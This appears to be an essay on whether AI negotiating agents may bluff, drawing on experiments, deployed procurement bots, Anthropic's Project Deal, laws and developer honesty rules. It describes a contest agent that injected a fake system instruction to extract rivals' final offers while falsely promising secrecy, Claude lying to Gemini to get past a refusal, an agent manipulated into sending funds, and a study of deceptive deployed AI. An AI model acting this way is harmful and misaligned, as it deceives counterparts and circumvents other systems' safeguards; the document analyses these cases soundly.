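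The survey is only loosely relevant to bluffing, because none of the five jobs involved haggling over a price as a seller. In the marketing story, the system exploits many people's belief that a quarter is more than a third to design an offer that looks better than a competitor's. The stricter standard would permit this, because the system never states anything false. The sample also has weaknesses, since nearly half of the 810 people recruited failed the attention checks or did not finish.

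The one difference was that participants assigned about half a point less responsibility to the person or organisation that benefited when an AI system had done the deceiving. This may partly reflect the study's design, since the AI versions included the developer as another party to blame. Köbis and colleagues found that people who deceive through a machine feel less like liars. If the difference in responsibility holds more widely, it compounds that problem, because other people also blame them slightly less.

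Judgements may depend on the kind of lie. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) separates lies about the outside world from cues that hide something about the robot itself. An AI negotiator can do both in one conversation, by inventing a rival bidder and concealing that it is a machine. A survey that asks only whether "deception by AI" is acceptable would miss this difference, as well as the difference between a bluff about price and a lie about airbags.

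### How people treat a machine across the table

People who judge deception by humans and machines the same way may still treat machines worse when money is at stake. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had 2,234 people bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

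In groups that included both players labelled human and players labelled AI, those labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round (£0.725 compared with £0.879). Other players left them out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, the first offer gave an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

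Some participants read that the AI players were independent agents, and others that people had delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second, too close to tell apart, so knowing that the AI acted for a person did not make participants treat it noticeably better. Someone who uses an AI negotiator may therefore be treated worse before the AI has said anything, whether honest or not.

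That loss looks larger than the loss from honesty. The simulations of bargaining between language models suggested that a principal whose system never lied might lose 1.3 points of a surplus of 100 to a counterpart that lied often, or about 3 per cent of what she would otherwise get. The comparison is rough, because a player can be shut out of a group of three but not out of a deal between one buyer and one seller. But the two losses are connected, because under the stricter standard a system could not say yes when a buyer asked "Am I talking to a person?", and if it declined to answer, she would conclude that she was not. For some principals, giving up the pretence of being human could matter more than giving up bluffs about price.

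*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) also suggests that a principal may gain by hiding the use of an AI negotiator. When participants could not tell whether a person or a language model was making the other side's decisions, an index of their payoffs averaged 0.71, about the same as the 0.69 when they knew they were dealing with a person. Godazgar and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that fairness, trust and cooperation can decline when people respond to a model's decisions.

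People may also lie more to machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reviews two findings that predate current language models. A survey by March of more than 90 experiments found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present, and Cohn and colleagues found that people cheat about three times as much with a machine as with a person. Neither finding is about haggling, but a similar pattern there would strengthen the complaint about unilateral disarmament. In the laptop example, an honest seller gains 50 from an honest buyer and 35 from one who bluffs. If buyers bluff to human sellers 20 per cent of the time, she averages 47. If they bluff to her machine 60 per cent of the time, she averages 41, even though the machine is as honest as she is.

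The disadvantage may not last. It was nearly twice as large in groups where most players were labelled human as in groups where most were labelled AI, so it could shrink as AI negotiators become common. Godazgar and colleagues also cite studies in which fair behaviour by the machine reduced the disadvantage. In their own game it stayed about the same over ten rounds, but the players were people who acted alike under either label and could not send messages. The experiment therefore could not test whether a system with a known record of honesty might earn better treatment.

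### Whether bargaining bots invite trust

Offering someone a smaller share is different from disbelieving what they say. A buyer might bargain harder with a machine because she thinks it has no feelings to hurt, and still believe everything it tells her about price. The group-bargaining game can't distinguish between the two because nobody in it made any claims.

One defence of bluffing depends on whether a statement invites trust, so it may apply differently to bots and salesmen. It covers the salesman but not the bot if people believe a bot's claim about its lowest price more readily than a salesman's, and it gives the bot the better excuse if they believe it less readily. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence on how people respond to AI negotiators as mixed, with some studies finding strong similarities to bargaining between people and others finding important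 differences. It proposes giving an agent the same manner against human and AI counterparts, to see whether warmth wins as much trust and information from people as from machines. Testing the defence of bluffing would take a different comparison, in which buyers hear "170 is my lowest price" from a seller labelled as either a person or a machine, then say how far they believe it. Their answers would come close to settling what convention currently leads people to expect.

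Whatever people expect of bots in general, a firm can encourage them to trust its own with a few instructions. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the instructions allowed an AI system to lie to persuade people of a given answer, told it to build rapport, and noted that the other person knew it as an adviser. The participants had signed a waiver acknowledging that it might deceive them. A shop could give its sales system nearly the same instructions and post a notice in place of the waiver. If friendliness and the title of adviser make people believe a system even after such a warning, the notice would excuse the firm's bluffing much less than it would excuse a poker player's.

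### Trust after a lie comes to light

The argument that bluffing depletes shared trust assumes that people trust machines less after discovering a deception. The best recent figures concern advice rather than bargaining. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface for exposing a language model's manipulative tactics and had people rate the AI's advice before and after a debriefing.

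| | Without the interface (250 people) | With the interface (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice, before and after | 4.91, then 3.93 | 3.76, then 3.15 |
| Intention to rely on it, before and after | 4.24, then 3.63 | 3.23, then 2.81 |

Trust fell in both groups, as the argument requires, but only partly. Even after the debriefing, people without the interface intended to rely on the advice more than people with the interface had intended to before it. Warning people while the advice is fresh seems to reduce their reliance on it more than telling them the truth later. This is discouraging for bargaining, where a buyer normally learns of a bluff only after she has paid, if at all.

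These ratings cover only one batch of advice. They do not measure how far distrust spreads from one system to another or from bluffs to other statements, and the economic argument depends on both.

### Honest opponents and flexible agents

People plausibly want the machines they face to be honest and their own to be flexible about honesty. The evidence is stronger for the second preference. When Köbis and colleagues let principals choose agents based on past die-roll reports, the principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The study used a simple cheating task, but it suggests that a provider whose system refuses to lie could lose customers to one whose system will lie.

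The survey by Sarkadi and colleagues does not show the expected split. Participants whom the system deceived rated its behaviour about 0.4 points less permissible, on a scale of 0 to 10, than those it helped. This difference is in the expected direction, but neither group differed significantly from people who read about strangers. People may be more even-handed about a story than about their own money, or they may have thought that each deceiver was just doing its job.

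People may support bluffing when asked about their own agent and a ban when asked about a seller's agent, without having changed their minds. This split, if real, does not count against a common rule, because in a prisoner's dilemma everyone would like to be the only one free to bluff. A more useful survey would ask people to choose a single rule for all AI negotiators before they knew whether they would be buying or selling, and whether the other side would be using a machine.

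Surveys can still show whether buyers take a bot's price claims at face value, and the trust-based defence of bluffing depends on whether they do. Surveys can also help predict who will try to evade an honesty rule. If customers prefer agents that lie for them, a regulator would do better to apply the rule to the companies that supply the systems than to rely on customers to choose honest ones.

Survey answers cannot show that a rule is right, since people may accept lies only because they have come to expect them. In Sarkadi and colleagues' survey, people who called themselves more religious, or placed themselves higher on the social scale, found deception by both people and machines more permissible. But how much a bluff wrongs a buyer does not depend on how religious or well off the people judging it are.

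## Deployed negotiators and the rules that already single out machines

Surveys and experiments use imagined or small-stakes negotiations, but companies have used AI negotiators for real contracts since at least 2021, mostly to buy goods and services from suppliers. A press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) lists Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as users. Company records could show how often deployed systems lie, but the companies and their software suppliers have mostly published information about speed and savings.

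### Automated supplier negotiation

Companies use AI negotiators mainly for contracts too small to justify a human buyer's time. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that about 20 per cent of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated. Hiring more buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart chose software from Pactum, whose founder said it improved the profitability of each supplier deal by 2.8 to 6.8 per cent (Fortune, 2021).

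A company that deploys an AI negotiator sets its limits in advance. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that Walmart's chatbot has precise limits on what it can concede, including on payment and termination terms. The chatbot reached deals with 68 per cent of the suppliers who took part, saved an average of 3 per cent, and could run 2,000 negotiations at once. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes tighter human control at Maersk, where a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone's semi-autonomous system can accept approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits, while people make the critical decisions.

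Approving the final agreement is a weak check on honesty. A manager who sees only a good price will not learn that the system got it by inventing a rival supplier. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. If it did so by learning about each supplier, that kind of tailoring makes the scale argument strongest.

None of the three companies appears to have published a count of its system's false statements. The systems may have less occasion to lie than the language models in simulations, because a chatbot that offers faster payment for a 2 per cent discount makes no claim about its limit. Some automated negotiation involves no conversation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that Maersk had held more than 10,000 electronic auctions by June 2023. In an auction, suppliers bid against each other and the buyer doesn't need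 to persuade anyone, although it could still cheat by planting a false bid.

Suppliers seem to like the chatbots. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75 per cent preferred Walmart's to a human, and Pactum advertises a figure of 82 per cent for its own software. These numbers are little evidence of honesty, since a supplier who believed a false limit has no reason to complain. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case about the Walmart and Maersk pilots, mentions difficulty in maintaining supplier relationships, but that could have many causes besides lying.

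Companies could probably count how often their systems lie. According to an article in Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum offers "full auditability", so an auditor could check the statements in the logs against the system's preset limits. But a company has good reasons not to publish the result. If its system overstates its limits, suppliers would learn to ignore the limits it states, and a record of false statements might help a supplier sue. Even a company whose system never lies may not want suppliers to study how it bargains. The lack of reported lies is therefore very weak evidence that these systems are honest.

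### Agents that traded real goods

The most detailed published trial is *Project Deal* (2026), run by the AI developer Anthropic. It gave 69 employees in San Francisco a budget of $100 each and an agent running on one of the company's Claude models. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system, and the employees could neither intervene nor approve deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from one of them. In that version the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods, such as a snowboard, to exchange.

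Anthropic had the employees' price limits and the agents' messages, which it would need to count bluffs, but it reports no count. It does quote one plainly false statement, from an agent arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog. The agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

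The agent's false claim about a new home seems to have gained it nothing. The ordinary standard wouldn't cover the claim, because nobody was basing a decision on it, but the stricter standard would forbid it. A ban on all false statements would prohibit some harmless chatter along with the bluffs, which is a reason to make penalties depend on how much a falsehood matters, as Evans and colleagues propose.

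Another employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent was looking for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend, then claimed to have walked until its boots had holes in them. The seller asked for $75, the agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Nobody would take the claim about the boots literally, so a sensible rule would exempt obvious role-play. But the rule would still have to cover some statements made in character, such as "This old cowboy can't go a cent over $60," which is a claim about a spending limit. Otherwise, a firm could give its system a comic accent and let it bluff.

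In two of the four markets, Anthropic assigned people at random to its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or to a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, $20.05. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities. The result still agrees with the simulations, in which model quality mattered much more than willingness to lie.

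People did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. If people overlook a loss of an eighth of the price, they are unlikely to notice the smaller losses that a bluff might cause, so a regulator who relied on complaints would receive very few.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively also made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial, so commercial agents facing strangers might behave worse.

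A contest run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University was more adversarial, though no goods changed hands. According to GlobeNewswire, people from more than 40 countries designed agents that played over 180,000 negotiations against each other. One of the high scorers, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from opening to best and final, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". The agent could see the answers and used them to take a large share of the surplus.

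That assurance was a lie with no close equivalent between people, since no human negotiator would write down her final offer just because she read an instruction to do so. It concerned neither the goods nor the agent's own limit, so the custom that excuses bluffs does not obviously cover it. The stricter standard forbids it. The trick worked far better than ordinary bluffing appears to in simulations, which suggests that the lies most worth forbidding between machines may be ones that people never had to consider. The stricter standard would not restrict "Therapist 2.0", another successful agent, whose designer told it to build rapport and then use everything it had learned to get the best deal.

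### Incidents that users have reported

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for deception by deployed AI systems of every kind. The number of incidents it found rose from 65 in the month from 12 October 2025 to 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, which is the source of the widely reported fivefold increase.

The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts, and a language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 meant the post showed clear evidence and an ordinary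 mistake was the less likely explanation. After removing duplicates and experiments, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents over five months. On a sample of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

None of the incidents they describe involves haggling over a price. In the closest case, Claude, working as a coding assistant, asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. When Gemini refused, Claude falsely said the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Claude deceived a counterpart to get something for a user, but the two weren't bargaining over terms. In a case involving money, someone manipulated an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund into sending about $270,000 in tokens.

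The method would also miss most bluffs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for AI systems that acted against the intentions of their users, developers or deployers, or hid their actions from them. A system that bluffs because its principal wants a good price does neither. The bluff might count if it broke the developer's rules, but the scoring instructions exclude behaviour that a user deliberately engineered. The method also depends on people noticing lies and posting them, and a buyer who believed a false limit would not have noticed the lie.

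The rise also does not show that AI systems became five times as deceptive. Several companies released more autonomous systems during those months, and people used them for more tasks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes from a change in how readily the systems deceive. More talk about deception cannot explain the whole rise, because posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold over the same period.

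Later counts suggest that the growth has been uneven. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory that grew out of the study recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. It had already reached about that level by March. Most of the year's reports came from software developers, who, unlike car buyers, see their systems' logs. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. This would help with bargaining only if the companies also counted lies told to counterparts on a customer's behalf.

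### Laws that apply only to machines

Much of the law on false statements already covers machines without mentioning them. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied the ordinary rule on misrepresentation and ordered the airline to compensate him, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

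A few laws go further and give people who use or build machines duties that a human speaker does not have. The table shows three of these laws and whether each would cover a seller's bot that tells a buyer "170 is my lowest price" when it would accept 100.

| Rule | In force | What it requires | Does it reach the bluff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Since July 2019 | Nobody may hide that a bot is a bot in order to deceive a person about what it says and so promote a sale | Possibly, if the bot also hides what it is |
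| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Since August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Since February 2025 | No AI system may use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Only in extreme cases |

California's law is narrower than its usual description as a disclosure requirement suggests. It applies when someone uses a bot online with the intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A seller whose bot pretends to be human and lies about the lowest price it will accept might be covered, if a court accepted that an ordinary bluff counts as deception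 about content. But a seller who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law, whatever the bot says about price. The law covers public-facing websites and apps, so a private portal for suppliers may fall outside it.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act places the disclosure duty on the company that provides the AI system, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The duty protects only human counterparts, so it does not apply between two AI negotiators. It also does not cover whether the system's statements about price are true.

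Both disclosure rules can still cost a principal money. If real counterparts treat machines as badly as players did in the group-bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the rules may cost principals more than a ban on bluffing would. Legislators have already accepted these rules for machines, which weakens the claim that burdening principals for the counterpart's benefit is unthinkable, though nobody seems to have weighed this cost when writing the laws.

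The disclosure rules, however, are weaker precedents for a stricter honesty standard than they look. They single out machines because only a machine can conceal that it is one. A human seller who never mentions being human misleads nobody, so the law holds people and machines to the same standard, that neither may pass for something else. A ban on bluffing, by contrast, would forbid machines from making statements that people may make. Disclosure is also far easier to check than bluffing, because the conversation alone shows whether a bot identified itself.

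Article 5(1)(a) is a closer precedent, because it restricts how a machine may influence people even when they know it is a machine. But it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A buyer who pays 150 for a laptop instead of 130 has hardly suffered significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation, and a firm would certainly argue that haggling is one of them.

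The article might cover a system that worked out that an elderly homeowner was frightened of debt and invented a series of deadlines until she sold far below the market price. It also mentions harm to groups, so it might cover mass bluffing. A regulator could use the scale argument to claim that taking $20 from each of a million buyers is significant harm to the group, even though no single buyer lost much. The text does not settle whether small losses can be added together in this way.

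Rules requiring accuracy cannot replace rules requiring honesty. Li and colleagues describe how regulators, particularly in Europe, have responded to AI systems' false statements by demanding greater accuracy. They argue that this can backfire, because people become less critical of a system that is usually right. An AI negotiator that misstates its limit already has the right figure in its instructions, so making it more accurate about the world will not stop it from bluffing.

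EU consumer law offers another model, in which the rules depend on who is selling. It forbids traders to rush customers into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. The rule applies to a shop whether its staff or its chatbot makes the claim, but not to a person selling her own laptop. Many of the worries about AI negotiators concern companies that bargain with consumers, and a rule of this kind would address those worries without requiring anyone to determine whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

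These laws show that legislators can define a bot or an AI system well enough to regulate it, and that firms can keep trading under such rules. They don't show that the rules are fair or reduce deception. None of the three machine-only rules requires a machine to be truthful about its reservation price once it has identified itself.

### What developers have adopted

Developers have gone further than legislators, at least on paper. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out even white lies, such as claiming to like a disappointing present. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute rules, but it is meant to work almost like one. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, although it may decline to reveal information. This is close to the stricter standard but somewhat stronger, since it also covers misleading people with true statements.

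The constitution exempts insincere statements from its honesty norms, such as lines in a role-play or an essay arguing one side at the user's request. The exemption makes sense because the person reading a role-play knows what it is. That reason doesn't cover bluffing in a negotiation, even when the principal knows the claim is false and asked for it, because the counterpart has not asked for a performance and may well take the claim as fact.

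OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also tells its models not to lie by default, and counts deliberately withholding important information as a kind of lying. The rule is worded in terms of the user, so whom it protects in a negotiation depends on which party is the user. When a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the customer is the user, so the rule protects her from the shop's bluffs by default. But the 2025 versions of the Spec let the shop override the rule with an explicit instruction. When a private seller uses an agent to bargain for her, she is the user, and the rule does not clearly protect the buyer.

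| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot bluffs to a customer | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the shop explicitly instructs otherwise |
| Private seller's agent bluffs to a buyer | Forbidden | Not clearly covered |
| Agent declines to state its limit | Allowed | Probably allowed, but withholding information from a user can count as lying |

OpenAI's default treats companies that bargain with the public differently from individuals who bargain for themselves. Some people would draw that distinction deliberately, but there is no sign that OpenAI did. It seems to result from a document written mainly about conversations between an assistant and the person it is assisting.

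Both companies justify honesty mainly by trust. Anthropic argues that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people increasingly need to be able to rely on what they say, and OpenAI's reasoning is similar. This matches the argument that lies damage trust, and the mention of influence adds some of the argument from scale. Anthropic's constitution also lists scale among the ways Claude differs from a human professional, along with the tendency of copies of one model to make the same mistakes. Neither company relies on the machine's lack of a stake or on the difficulty of catching its lies.

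Both reasons apply more naturally to an assistant's answers than to its price claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs to trust the answer, but an experienced buyer doesn't expect "170 is my lowest price" to be true. The companies also have a commercial motive, because a reputation for lying would damage everything else they sell. Anthropic's choice is therefore decent evidence that a developer can want the stricter standard and still do business, but it adds little to the moral case for that standard.

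Adopting a standard also doesn't ensure that models meet it. In simulated negotiations, models from both companies often lied. The documents bind only the companies that wrote them, so a principal who wants a system that bluffs can use an open model whose developer has made no such promise. A company can also revise its own document whenever it likes.
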